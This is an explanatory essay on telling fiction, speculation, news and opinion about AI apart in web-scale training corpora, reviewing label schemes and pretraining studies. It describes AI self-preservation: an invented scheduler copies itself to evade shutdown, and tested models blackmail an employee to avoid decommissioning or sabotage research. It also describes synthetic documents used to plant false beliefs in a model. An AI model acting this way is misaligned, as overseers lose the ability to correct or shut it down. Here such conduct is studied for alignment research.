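# Telling fiction, speculation and factual reporting about AI apart in web-scale text corpora

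## What register, genre and fiction mean for web text

Register identification, also called genre identification, sorts texts by kind (news report, recipe, short story) instead of by subject. Linguists began it to describe how language varies between situations, and computer scientists have since automated it for collections too large for anyone to read. It is now also useful because companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on text from the web. In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) describe these models as next-word predictors that rely on patterns in vast amounts of existing text, and point out that popular training datasets have included large collections of novels since the first GPT model. Text about artificial intelligence is hard to sort because science fiction, forecasts, philosophers' puzzles and news of real incidents can all describe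 the same behaviour in much the same vocabulary.

In an invented example, a computer system that schedules deliveries at a cold-storage depot resists a shutdown. A short story might describe the event like this.

> Marit typed the stop command and waited. The fans in the rack did not slow. On the second screen, the scheduler had already opened a session on the backup machine and was moving itself over line by line. "Not tonight," she told it, and went to look for the breaker.

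A philosopher might turn the same event into a thought experiment.

> Suppose a depot's scheduling system has a single goal, to keep deliveries on time, and a technician is about to shut it down, which would make tonight's deliveries late. Would the system copy itself to the backup machine first? If so, a harmless goal is enough to produce resistance to shutdown.

A local newspaper would write it up as news.

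> A scheduling system at the Brennick cold-storage depot copied itself to a backup machine on Tuesday night after a technician ordered it to shut down, the operator said. Staff cut the power eleven minutes later, and forty deliveries ran late.

And a columnist would have a view.

> Operators who install software that can copy itself past a stop command should not act surprised when it does. Brennick got off lightly. Any firm that runs such a system ought to keep a person beside a working switch, and the regulator should say so before winter.

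A program that sorts by topic would group all four texts together, but they differ in what a reader can fairly object to. Someone who reads the news item may conclude that a depot's deliveries ran late after an incident on a Tuesday night, and can complain if that did not happen. Someone who reads the story may find it dull, but cannot object that Marit does not exist. The thought experiment should be judged on its reasoning, whether or not any such depot was ever built. The column takes the incident for granted and argues about blame and policy, so a reader can accept every fact in it and still disagree.

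The news item deceives nobody when it is introduced as an invented example. If someone pastes it into a web page without the introduction, the same text becomes a false news report.

### Register and genre

Register and genre come from different branches of the study of language. Register belongs to corpus linguistics, which studies language by counting features in large collections of text, and especially to the work of Douglas Biber. *Register, Genre, and Style*, by Biber and Conrad, defines a register as a variety of language associated with a situation of use, including its communicative purposes. To describe a register, an analyst describes the situation, finds the words and structures that are common in texts from it, and then explains how the language serves the situation. In face-to-face conversation, people respond to each other, usually about their own lives, so "I", "you" and questions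 are frequent. A news reporter addresses nobody in particular and seldom has reason to mention private feelings, so all three are rare in news reports.

These differences are matters of proportion. News reports contain pronouns and conversations contain nouns, and Biber and Conrad stress that very few registers have a word or construction of their own. They also hold that the situation is more basic than the wording, because people find themselves in a conversation and then begin to say "you". A classifier has to work in the opposite direction and infer the situation from the words, which it can often do well, though not with certainty.

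The sense of "genre" relevant here comes from discourse analysis, the study of how people use language in social settings. Askehave (1999) quotes John Swales's 1990 definition of a genre as "a class of communicative events" that share a set of purposes. The expert members of a community recognise those purposes, which shape the structure, content and style of the texts. Biber and Conrad use the word more narrowly, for the conventions that structure a complete text, such as the way a letter opens and closes. Such a convention may appear only once in a document, whereas the features of a register run throughout. Everyday usage is looser than either definition, and Swales reports having heard "genre" applied to types of elevator.

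The difference between register and genre matters little when sorting web pages. Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning*, observe that researchers often use the terms interchangeably and that in classification the choice between them is largely a matter of preference. Both traditions focus on a text's purpose. A program that learns from examples will also use any cue that helps, whether that is a low rate of pronouns throughout the text or a single "Dear Sir" at the top.

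Neither tradition has a fixed rule for how broad or narrow a category should be. Academic prose is a register, and so are research articles, medical research articles and the methods sections of medical research articles. Biber and Conrad say that no level is the correct one and that the choice depends on the goal of the study. "Fiction" can likewise be a single category or several dozen.

### Narrative, fictional, true

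Much confusion about stories in training data comes from treating three properties as one: whether a text narrates a sequence of events involving agents, whether it presents those events as having happened, and whether they did happen.

Narrativity is the extent to which a text shows the qualities of narrative, such as progression in time, causal links, agents and events, according to the survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026). Older theory classed texts as either narrative or not, while later theory treats narrative as a matter of degree. To measure it, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) rated passages on eleven dimensions of agency, setting and events in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*. These include how far the text shows events through one character's eyes, how central conflict is, and whether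 one event causes the next. One of their examples begins "I walked into the interview room and immediately noticed the panel". It conveys emotion and a change of state but leaves time and place vague. The passage could come from a forum post about a real job interview or from a novel, and the eleven dimensions would not distinguish the two because none of them concerns whether the interview took place.

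Their rule for events also matters for speculation. An event must be a bounded occurrence at a particular time, and hypothetical, negated and future events do not count. Under this rule, the depot story and the depot news item contain many events, while the thought experiment contains almost none, although its content is the same. Opinion writing can fall anywhere on the scale, and *ARGUS* (2026) measures narrative features in argumentative texts to study how they affect persuasion.

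Literary scholarship has helped to blur narrative with fiction. Martinez and Scheffel (2003), in *Narratology and Theory of Fiction*, relay the theorist Gérard Genette's complaint that narratology, the study of narrative, treated fictional narrative as the standard case of all narrative. The two categories overlap, but a memoir is a narrative that isn't fiction, and a description of a unicorn, Schaeffer's example in *Fictional vs. Factual Narration*, is fiction that isn't a narrative.

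Fiction also differs from falsehood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) points out that a physics textbook doesn't become fiction because it contains mistakes. A historical novelist may also invent scenes that happen to match what occurred, and the book is still a novel. Janet Cooke won a Pulitzer Prize for "Jimmy's World", an article she wrote for the Washington Post in 1980, but returned it because she had made much of the story up. The usual classification still counts the article as non-fiction, since Cooke offered it to readers as fact. For sorting purposes, then, a factual report is a text that presents events as having happened, whether or not it is accurate. The philosopher Harry Deutsch disagrees and calls Cooke's article fiction masquerading as fact, arguing that she did everything a fiction writer does.

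| Text | Narrativity | Offered as having happened? | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate memoir | High | Yes | Yes |
| "Jimmy's World" | High | Yes | Largely not |
| Novel whose inventions match real events by chance | High | No | Yes |
| The depot story | High | No | No |
| The depot thought experiment | Low | No, only supposed | Beside the point |

The usual classification of Cooke's article relies on what she was doing with the text, and most philosophers of fiction also focus on what the author is doing. John Searle held that the author of fiction pretends to assert things, without meaning to deceive, and that the author's intentions make a text fiction, not its textual features. For Gregory Currie, the author intends readers to make-believe the content because they recognise that intention. Kendall Walton gives less weight to the author and counts a text as fiction if its function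 is to serve as a prop in a game of make-believe. This has the odd result that some vividly written histories count as fiction. Stacie Friend rejects a strict definition and treats fiction and non-fiction as broad genres. Made-up material counts towards fiction and fidelity to fact counts against it, but no single feature decides. Friend's account is the closest of these to how a classifier works, because a classifier also weighs many imperfect cues. However, Friend also considers the author's intentions and the context, while a program can use only the traces they leave.

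On any of these views, wording alone does not determine whether a text is fiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no feature of style or syntax that distinguishes fiction, because nonfiction writers can imitate any feature proposed. Schaeffer makes the same point with David Hume's observation that the same text can serve as fiction for one reader and fact for another. Authors have to signal which they mean, and they often do so outside the main text, in a title or on a cover. Automatic sorting may still work, since fictional and factual texts generally differ in their language, though no difference is guaranteed.

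This scheme needs a separate category for speculation. Schaeffer separates thought experiments from stories by how people judge them: thought experiments as conclusive or faulty, and stories by whether they draw readers into their world. Studies with other purposes merge the two. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), which looks at what people ask chatbots to write, counts a request as fiction if the content is "imaginative, speculative, or not grounded in real-world facts". By this definition, 195,271 of 573,453 English-language conversations, or 34%, asked for fiction. The definition is deliberately broad, which suits a study of what readers want, but it would count requests for both the depot thought experiment and the depot story as fiction.

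### Crawls, classifiers and their scores

A web crawl is a collection of web pages saved by a program that follows links from one page to the next. Crawls supply much of the text in a pretraining corpus, the body of writing from which a language model first learns to predict words. Dolma, the open corpus from which Johnson and colleagues took their passages, holds more than three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, news, encyclopedias, books and social media.

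Web-scale corpora are too large to label by hand. A text classifier is a program that assigns labels to documents. People label a sample, and the program learns which features of the text go with which label, then labels the rest. In the simplest case, each document gets exactly one label. Multi-label classification allows several labels or none, so the Brennick column could count as both opinion and news, and a page of menu links could go unlabelled. Usually the program computes a score for each label and assigns every label whose score passes a threshold.

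Three measures describe how well this works. Suppose that a collection holds 1,000 documents about AI, that 100 of them are fiction, and that a classifier labels 80 documents as fiction, 60 of them rightly. Precision is the share of assigned labels that are right: 60 of 80, or 0.75. Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier found: 60 of 100, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the lower value:

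F1 = 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

Accuracy alone would make the program look better at identifying fiction than it is. It labeled 940 of the 1,000 documents correctly, but a program that never used the fiction label would get 900 right without finding any fiction. Precision also depends on how common fiction is. If only 10 of the 1,000 documents were fiction and the program's error rates stayed the same, it would find 6 of them and wrongly label about 22 others as fiction, so its precision would drop to roughly 0.21.

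In *Fact from Fiction*, Feldkamp, Lassche and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to find serialised novels in Danish newspapers printed between 1818 and 1848. The best one had a precision of 0.88, a recall of 0.93 and an F1 of 0.91 for fiction, which is strong evidence that the language of fiction and non-fiction differs. But they balanced their sample so that fiction and non-fiction were equally common, and precision would fall wherever fiction is scarcer. They also counted biographies as fiction, because the biographies in these newspapers read like novels and often shared their structure. The score therefore measures agreement with a category based partly on narrative form, and a classifier that learned this category would tend to label a novelistic account of a real person as fiction.

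### Why the open web is harder than a library

Readers can identify a novel in a library because a publisher sold it as a novel, the cover probably says so, and a cataloguer gave it a shelf mark. On the web, no gatekeeper makes writers follow the norms of a recognised kind of writing. Henriksson and colleagues note that the large web datasets used to train language models typically lack any record of each text's type. They quote a 1997 remark by Kessler and colleagues that the problems of genre classification become salient only with large and mixed collections like the World Wide Web.

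Early researchers avoided part of the difficulty by choosing their categories first and then collecting pages that fit them. Classifiers trained on these pages did poorly on ordinary web text, which is one reason later projects, such as the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE), sampled the open web instead. Many pages on the open web fit no category well, and some are hybrids, with features of two or more registers.

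According to Johnson and colleagues, raw documents in Dolma often include navigation menus, lists of unrelated items and broken fragments, and they range from three-sentence forum posts to articles of several thousand words. Cleaning removes much of this clutter, but it can also remove evidence of genre, such as a "Short fiction" banner or a link back to the opinion page. Schaeffer says authors often rely on signals from outside the text, and these are examples.

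A website's address helps identify a page's genre, but Johnson and colleagues found narrative qualities so unevenly spread that they warn against treating any one source as uniform. The problem is an old one, since the Danish newspapers printed instalments of novels among the news and advertisements. Always guessing the most common genre is no better. News is the largest genre in every South Slavic web corpus described in *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026), so a program that called every page news would be right more often than with any other single label, but it would never find a story. All four depot texts could appear on one person's blog, and if a crawl kept only the main text and the site's name, only their wording would distinguish them.

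## What a language model learns from stories and reports about AI

A company that trains a language model might want to treat the four depot texts differently. It might drop the short story, on the theory that a model trained on stories about disobedient machines will behave like them, and keep the news item, because a model needs information about what AI systems have done to answer questions about AI. It might also worry that the model will describe Marit's scheduler and the incident to users as real. A program can apply such a policy only if each document has a register label.

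Labels have other uses, since the mix of registers in a corpus also affects a model's scores on standard tests. For text about AI, though, the case for labels depends on two assumptions: that descriptions of AI in the training text change how the model behaves, and that a story has a different effect from a report of the same events. Researchers have good evidence for the first assumption but very little about the second.

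### Adding and removing text about AI

A misaligned AI system acts against what its developers and users intend, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. Some researchers suspect that models learn this behaviour partly from descriptions of AI systems that misbehave, and call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training language models from scratch and changing only the text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and was far smaller than the models behind commercial chatbots. It was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents, with some multiple-choice questions.

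The unfiltered model trained on the web text unchanged. For the filtered model, the team deleted most documents that mention AI and repeated other documents to replace them. Two more models trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents written by other language models. The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the total. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems taking a misaligned action, while the other's described AI systems behaving well in the same kinds of situation.

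The team then told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 questions, each with a short scenario and a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly to the model's own. The main set of 2,671 questions was based on essays, blog posts and podcasts about AI risk, along with the scenario *AI 2027*. The synthetic documents covered the situations in these questions. The other 1,503 questions were based on a textbook, and no synthetic document covered them, so they test whether an effect spreads beyond the situations in the training text.

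| Training text | Main questions | Held-out questions | Main, after post-training | Held-out, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misalignment documents added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Alignment documents added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Choosing at random would give 50% misaligned choices. Removing text about AI lowered the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, and adding good examples lowered it much further, to 9%. Both improvements carried over to the held-out questions. The documents about misaligned AI raised the share only to 51% and made no difference on the held-out questions.

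The gap between the unfiltered and filtered models calls for some caution. The team trained only one model per condition, because each run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, so nobody knows how much two runs on the same text would differ. Their error margins, of one or two percentage points, reflect only changes in prompt wording and answer order. The unfiltered model was also the most likely to pick an answer by its position. Since the team presented every question in both orders, a model that always picked the first answer would score exactly 50%. Some of the difference between 45% and 31% may therefore come from this position bias rather than from how AI systems behave in the training text. The drop to 9% is much harder to explain by position bias.

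Before releasing a model, developers use post-training to turn it from a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. Tice and colleagues put all four models through the same post-training, with about two million example conversations followed by pairs of better and worse answers. The last two columns of the table give the results when the prompt also told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained with the alignment documents was still well ahead. Surprisingly, the model trained with the misalignment documents now did better than the unfiltered one. The team suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to suppress in post-training.

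The effect of misalignment documents also depends on when the model sees them. In another run, the team saved these documents for a final billion tokens of base training. Misaligned choices rose to 74% on the main questions and 68% on the held-out ones. After post-training, the rate on the main questions was still 43%, so bad examples can do lasting harm. Stories in a web crawl, however, are scattered through the whole corpus, as the added documents were in the run where they did little damage.

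Good examples also have limits. All four models, including the one that had scored 9%, became broadly misaligned when the team trained them further on harmful medical, financial or sporting advice.

### How much of this is about fiction

Tice and colleagues built the filtered corpus by removing documents that contained terms on a blocklist. Some terms were enough on their own, including the names of fictional machines such as HAL 9000 and Skynet, the names of AI companies and safety organisations, and technical terms such as "transformer". A word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", led to removal only if the document also contained a word such as "kills", "dangerous" or "goals". This rule would remove even a report on a robot football match if it mentioned goals.

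The list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining text and 7.88% of the later material. Flagged documents included a news item about a public meeting on military AI, a podcast transcript, and an opinion essay on kinds of AI developers should avoid. The team accepted low precision in exchange for high recall, designing the list to catch all 230 documents about misaligned AI and hostile machines in a hand-labelled set of 529 while removing less than a tenth of the training text. Because they fitted the list to those 230 documents, its recall on the rest of the web may be lower. More importantly here, the filter removed stories, news, essays and research papers together, so the result doesn't show that removing science fiction in particular caused the model's improvement.

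The synthetic documents mix registers in the same way. The prompt that produced them specified a type of document, such as a research paper, news article, lecture transcript, textbook chapter, science fiction passage or film summary. One sample news article is written as a factual report, but it describes made-up events in which an AI at an invented San Francisco laboratory chose to make its reasoning easier for people to follow. In a sample thriller passage, an escaped AI considers conquest and decides against it. All of these went into the same mix, and Tice and colleagues give no results by document type. A developer can conclude from the 9% that descriptions of well-behaved AI help, but not whether the thrillers, the textbooks or the news articles produced the effect.

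The team tried two training sets made up only of stories. One was out-of-copyright fiction with kindly AI characters added, so that Huckleberry Finn, for example, has a happy and steadfast AI companion. The other held 28,872 stories about a virtuous entity called by a special symbol instead of the word "AI". Models trained on either set did much worse on the misalignment questions than those trained on the scenario-based documents.

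The comparison does not establish that fiction has little effect. The scenario-based documents dealt with the situations used in the test, while the stories were mostly set in lower-stakes situations. The scenario-based documents also average about 740 tokens, nearly all of them about what an AI did and why, whereas the reworked classics average about 169,000 tokens, many of them about scenery, plot and other characters. Tice and colleagues mention these explanations and add that a 6.9-billion-parameter model may be too small to apply a lesson from a low-stakes story to a high-stakes decision.

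### Stories about a well-behaved AI

Better evidence that fiction can change behaviour comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its researchers had found that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in invented workplace scenarios. In one scenario, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee is about to decommission it and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed the employee.

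*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates the cause. The safety training of the Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of chats, so it gave them little guidance for tasks in which they act on their own with software tools. The researchers believe that in such tasks a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how an AI is expected to behave. On this hypothesis, the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it in the usual way.

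In a supporting experiment, researchers changed the name of the AI in a scenario about sabotaging research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had another name than when it was called Claude, though it still did so quite often under its own name. This suggests that safety training attached good behaviour to a character called Claude and did less for AI characters in general. It does not show that the model's expectations of other AI characters came from fiction, because news reports, forum arguments and research papers also describe AI systems with other names.

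The team then tried to change those expectations with stories. They showed a pretrained model the company's constitution for Claude, which sets out how Claude should think and act, and had it write fiction about an AI that lives up to it. The stories were clearly fictional and not about blackmail or the other temptations in the tests. The researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary chat transcripts, and compared it with a model trained on the transcripts alone. The model trained on the stories took misaligned actions significantly less often.

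In this experiment, recognisable stories caused a model to behave differently in situations that the stories did not depict. The reworked classics ran to about 881 million tokens, some sixty times as much text as the Anthropic stories, yet achieved less than their makers had hoped. But the two teams used different models and tests, and the Anthropic stories were about the AI's conduct, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much fiction a given effect requires.

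Larger mixtures had larger effects. Training on documents about the constitution together with stories lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories may not account for all of this fall, because the mixture also contained imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. A separate comparison comes closer to isolating their effect. Adding about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to documents of that kind lowered the rates of blackmail and other misaligned choices by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. Many of these stories were about ordinary difficult conversations. They narrated the AI character's inner life, such as how it set boundaries or coped with self-criticism. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which feature of the stories matters, and that any set of stories about a kind and ethical AI might work.

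Other kinds of text can have the same effect. The team wrote chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Three million tokens of these chats improved behaviour as much as about 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the tests. Another finding may explain why. When the team trained a model on transcripts in which an assistant passed up the harmful option, misaligned choices fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also reasoned openly about its values, they fell to about 3%. A story can also give reasons, through the narrator or a character's thoughts, so stories may work because they explain behaviour rather than because their events are invented.

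Kutasov and colleagues also claim that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction, but none of their experiments tests this inference. Good stories may improve a model's behaviour whatever made it bad, so the improvement doesn't show that science fiction was the cause. Testing the claim would require training a model on a corpus that leaves out science fiction but keeps all the news, research and argument about AI. The filtered model of Tice and colleagues doesn't provide this test, because its corpus excluded the science fiction and the other text about AI together. Making the right corpus would take a program that can tell the two apart, so even people who doubt the claim have a good reason to want one.

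### Whether a model remembers that a text was fiction

Readers of Sherlock Holmes stories learn that he lived in Baker Street without coming to believe that he existed. They remember the content along with the fact that someone made it up. If language models did this reliably, developers would have little reason to delete fiction. They could leave stories in the corpus and perhaps add a line at the top of each one labeling it as fiction.

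In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how training on false factual claims, rather than stories, affects a language model. They trained Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, on documents that treat a false claim as true. For each of 24 claims, they used 40,000 synthetic documents, including academic papers, news articles and textbook passages, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Some claims were plausible, such as a golfer's refusal in 2022 to move to a rival tour. Others contradicted basic science, such as a law by which gravity weakens with the cube of distance. After training, the model usually repeated the false claim, used it in rough calculations and defended it in debate, but it tended to abandon the most absurd claims under scrutiny.

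The researchers then began every document with a warning that the text was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version listed the false passages, and another called the text a fake from "Makebelievistan". The warnings weakened the model's belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the more plausible ones. The model absorbed these claims even though it could interpret the warnings. When the researchers asked it directly whether such a document was trustworthy, it cited the warning and identified the content as false.

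An instruction to pretend had a very different effect. In this version, the team trained the model on chats that each opened with a notice that certain facts were false but that the model must act as if they were true. When the team removed the notice and asked ordinary questions, the model no longer showed the false beliefs. A warning does not change the model's task, because training still pushes it to predict every false sentence in the document. An instruction to pretend gives the model a role in which the false sentences are the right ones to produce. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training then changes the role and leaves the model's usual truthful character alone, though they did not look inside the model to check.

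This protection was complete only in chats. When the researchers put an instruction to pretend at the start of ordinary documents, it stopped the model from believing the absurd facts. It also weakened belief in the other facts on one demanding test, but did not eliminate it. This limits the instruction's use in pretraining, where most of the text is ordinary documents.

A short story usually signals that it is fiction through its title, where it was published and how it is told, rather than by announcing that it is false or instructing anyone to pretend. Slocum and colleagues attached their warnings to expository prose, so their results don't show whether a model might respond better to a novel's style than to an explicit warning. They did try subtler cues to reliability. Replacing the invented experts and institutions in the documents with famous ones made no clear difference, nor did removing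 such names entirely, although putting technical passages into everyday language weakened belief on some tests. Earlier work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues had suggested that models can learn to trust sources that look reliable. If so, the tendency was too weak to show up in these experiments.

For the *FictionalQA* dataset, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent 100 events and write each of them up as news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. They trained several models on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text, then tested them on multiple-choice questions about the events, using only questions that a strong model had failed to answer without the documents. Accuracy rose, and it rose more in larger models. The models learned about as much when the researchers left all the news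 articles or all the blog posts out of training, so what they learned did not depend on seeing the events in one particular format.

Accuracy also rose, though slightly less, on questions about events that the researchers had kept out of training. Part of the gain must therefore come from learning what these invented worlds tend to be like, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues could not separate that part from memory of particular facts.

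The experiment shows that models learn invented events, but it was not designed to show whether they also learn that the events are invented. The researchers avoided science fiction and fantasy and imitated ordinary web pages, so a person who came across one of the documents would take it for a report. A quiz of this kind also can't distinguish remembering an event from believing it happened. Someone who answers "Baker Street" when asked where Sherlock Holmes lived may know that he is fictional. To find out whether a model has learned that the events are invented, a researcher has to ask it whether they happened.

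### An experiment on genre alone

The evidence so far supports two claims. Fiction can shift a model's behaviour, and labelling a text as untrue does not reliably stop a model from absorbing it. Developers still can't tell from this evidence whether to treat a story about a disobedient AI differently from a news report about one, because none of the four teams compared stories and reports that describe the same AI behaviour.

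Kutasov and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of a text's form. They took several sets of documents about Claude's constitution and turned each into chats that conveyed the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the chats, though the gap was smaller on open-ended questions. This suggests that form can matter even when the content is the same. But stories and reports differ in other ways than documents and chats do, and a model that knows a constitution doesn't necessarily act on it.

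A direct test would begin with a set of situations and two outcomes for each. In the depot, for example, the scheduler either copies itself to the backup machine or lets the technician stop it. The experimenter would present each outcome as a short story, a news report, a thought experiment and an opinion essay, train a separate model on each of the eight combinations, and compare them with a model that received none of these texts. The prompt that Tice and colleagues used already has separate slots for the situation, the action and the type of document, so an experimenter could change only the document type.

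Keeping the content equal would be harder. The four depot texts could not be used unchanged, because the thought experiment includes the scheduler's goal, the news item gives no motive, and the columnist blames the operators. The results on open reasoning suggest that differences like these could easily outweigh any effect of register. Each version would need the same action, motive and consequences, and about the same number of words on the AI's behaviour.

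If stories and reports are matched too closely, though, they lose the features of their genres. The report might have to quote a machine's inner monologue, for example, or the story might have to leave out scenery and other characters. Experimenters should therefore test both a matched set and a natural set. If natural stories and reports had different effects but matched ones did not, the difference would come from what stories usually contain rather than from their being fiction. Readers who haven't seen the prompts should check what each text in both sets appears to be, because a language model told to write a news article may well write an essay and add a dateline.

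A simpler variant would change only the heading. The same account of the depot incident would appear under "Short fiction" for one model and "Local news" for another, so any difference between the models would come from the heading. The disclaimer experiments give some reason to expect a small difference, at least where the events are plausible.

The tests after training would have to score the model's behavior, its fiction and its factual claims separately. One test would put the model in charge of an unfamiliar system and see what it does when somebody tries to switch it off. Another would ask it to continue a story about such a system. A third would ask whether a scheduling system has ever copied itself to escape a shutdown. A model that treats the stories as fiction might write different stories after training on them, but it would act as before when working as an assistant and would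 not report the depot incident as a fact. After training on the news version, it might well report the incident as a fact.

This experiment need not take much compute. Tice and colleagues found that documents in the last billion tokens of base training changed behaviour more than the same kinds of document spread throughout. With that method, an experimenter could run each of the eight combinations three times to see how much results vary by chance, and the 24 runs together would process less than 5% of the tokens in one full training run. The most important comparison would still need a full-length run, with the documents scattered as they are in a crawl, because the timing of the misalignment documents affected the results so much.

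The outcome would affect which labels are worth having. If stories and reports of the same behaviour changed a model equally, a developer who wanted to influence how it behaves would do better to sort documents by what the AI in them does, and to use register labels only for questions of fact. If stories had a weaker effect than reports, deleting them would achieve little. If they had a stronger effect, developers would have reason to find the stories first, and mistaking fiction for reporting, or the reverse, would matter more.

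## Choosing the categories: what existing label schemes do with fiction, news and opinion

A classifier can assign only the labels on its list. If the list has no label for fiction, the classifier will give stories the same label as some other kind of text, and users will not be able to separate them afterwards. Several research groups have published label schemes for the open web, so a developer rarely has to start from nothing. But the schemes disagree about where stories and opinion essays belong, and none has a category for speculation.

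### CORE and its 47 subregisters

Many current register labels go back to CORE, a corpus built by Jesse Egbert, Douglas Biber and Mark Davies. In November and December 2012 they searched Google for very common three-word English sequences, saved a fixed number of pages from each search and drew a random sample. A sequence such as "one of the" can appear in a recipe, a sermon or a match report, so these searches do not favour any one subject or register. The finished corpus holds nearly 50,000 documents.

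The researchers drew up the categories during annotation, revising the list over several rounds to fit the documents. Four Amazon Mechanical Turk workers read each document and followed a decision tree. The first questions, about the text's basic situation, led to one of eight main registers: Narrative, Opinion, Informational description, Informational persuasion, How-to, Interactive discussion, Lyrical or Spoken. Further questions led, where possible, to a subregister. The final list had 47 subregisters, though Henriksson and colleagues count 44.

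A document received a label if at least two of its four readers chose that label. When two readers chose Narrative and two chose Opinion, the document got both labels. When all four disagreed, the document got none.

A list made this way reflects what was common and recognisable in the sample. Travel blogs appeared often enough to get their own subregister, while forecasts and thought experiments have none. The sample contains no social media and predates almost everything written about today's chatbots. A team that started from current writing about AI might well choose different categories.

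### A Narrative label that mostly means news

The full CORE scheme has a Short story label under Narrative, but the shorter version that researchers now apply to very large corpora does not. Henriksson and colleagues use 25 classes: nine main registers (CORE's eight plus Machine-translated) and 16 subregisters. They left out categories that were rare or poorly defined, but kept recipes, which have only 189 examples in CORE, because they are easy to recognise. The only subregisters under Narrative are News report, Sports report and Narrative blog, so an annotator can label a short story only as Narrative.

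Stories are a small part of what the Narrative label covers. *Intersecting Register and Genre* (Myntti, Repo and colleagues, 2024), which uses a similar reduced scheme, reports that CORE's 21,534 Narrative documents include 11,785 news reports, 3,620 narrative blogs, 3,164 sports reports and 2,965 documents with no subregister. If the annotators followed the scheme, all the short stories are in this last group, so they make up at most 14% of Narrative. The true share is probably well below that, since Henriksson and colleagues note that the language of these documents is closer to informational description.

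The same labels are attached to a corpus large enough to train language models. HPLT, short for High-Performance Language Technologies, is a European project that publishes web text in nearly 200 languages, and its second version comes with labels from the 25-class classifier. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) report about 545 billion tokens of Narrative and 404 billion tokens of News in the English part. Taken at face value, these figures give

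404 / 545 ≈ 0.74

so about three quarters of Narrative would be news. The remaining 141 billion tokens would have to hold the sports reports, the narrative blogs and everything else that tells of events. In CORE, documents without a subregister make up 30% of Narrative once the news reports are set aside. The same proportion here would come to about 43 billion tokens, or 8% of Narrative, and only some of that would be fiction. A developer who deleted Narrative in order to remove stories about disobedient machines would mostly be deleting news.

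The arithmetic is only a rough guide, because the HPLT counts do not nest properly. Description of a thing or person has 781 billion tokens, more than the 695 billion of its parent register, Informational description. The published totals for parents and subregisters may therefore come from different selections of documents, and some of the 404 billion tokens of News may lie outside the 545 billion of Narrative. A document with several labels can also count towards several totals. A classifier assigned the labels, applying every one that scored above 0.4, and the counts describe a version of the corpus without the project's final cleaning. The 8% estimate also applies a share of documents to a number of tokens, although stories may be longer than match reports. The hand-labelled CORE counts do nest, and they also show that most of Narrative is not fiction.

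The mix of texts within Narrative varies between languages and releases, so a user has to check the particular language and release. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes the next release, which has register labels for 104 languages. Narrative tends to be the most common register, and News report is especially frequent within it. In the previous release, the most frequent subregisters across languages were Narrative blog and Encyclopedia article. The researchers think more thorough deduplication explains the change. Neither release has a label for counting stories.

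CORE's Opinion category needs similar care, because only 5,242 of its 10,754 documents are opinion blogs. The rest include reviews, advice and sermons, while newspaper editorials come under Informational persuasion. Someone looking for columns like the one about the Brennick depot would have to search both main registers, and would also find many hotel reviews in Opinion and many sales pages in Informational persuasion.

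### Schemes that do have a place for fiction

Taja Kuzman and colleagues made X-GENRE by combining CORE with two smaller collections. It has nine classes: News, Opinion/Argumentation, Information/Explanation, Instruction, Promotion, Legal, Forum, Prose/Lyrical and Other. The merger discarded 15 of CORE's subregisters and their texts, according to *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for programs that compare writing styles. Fiction falls under Prose/Lyrical, along with poems and song lyrics.

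Converting labels from one scheme to the other can reintroduce the Narrative problem. The published mapping turns Narrative documents without a subregister into Prose/Lyrical, and Henriksson and colleagues object because such documents read more like informational description. It also turns narrative blogs into Opinion/Argumentation, although a diary entry need not express an opinion. A conversion can't recover a distinction that the original annotators never recorded, so a Prose/Lyrical class made from 25-class labels would contain a good deal of non-fiction.

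Serge Sharoff's Functional Text Dimensions scheme rates each text on 18 dimensions instead of assigning it a single category. Each rating reflects how similar the text is to prototypes, which are clear examples of a function such as reporting or arguing. The dimensions include how fictional the content is, how strongly the text argues for a view and how far it reports recent events. A fable written to warn readers about AI could score high on both fiction and argument. Ratings suit such hybrid documents well, but they require many more judgements per text, and users must still choose a cut-off before they can keep or remove texts.

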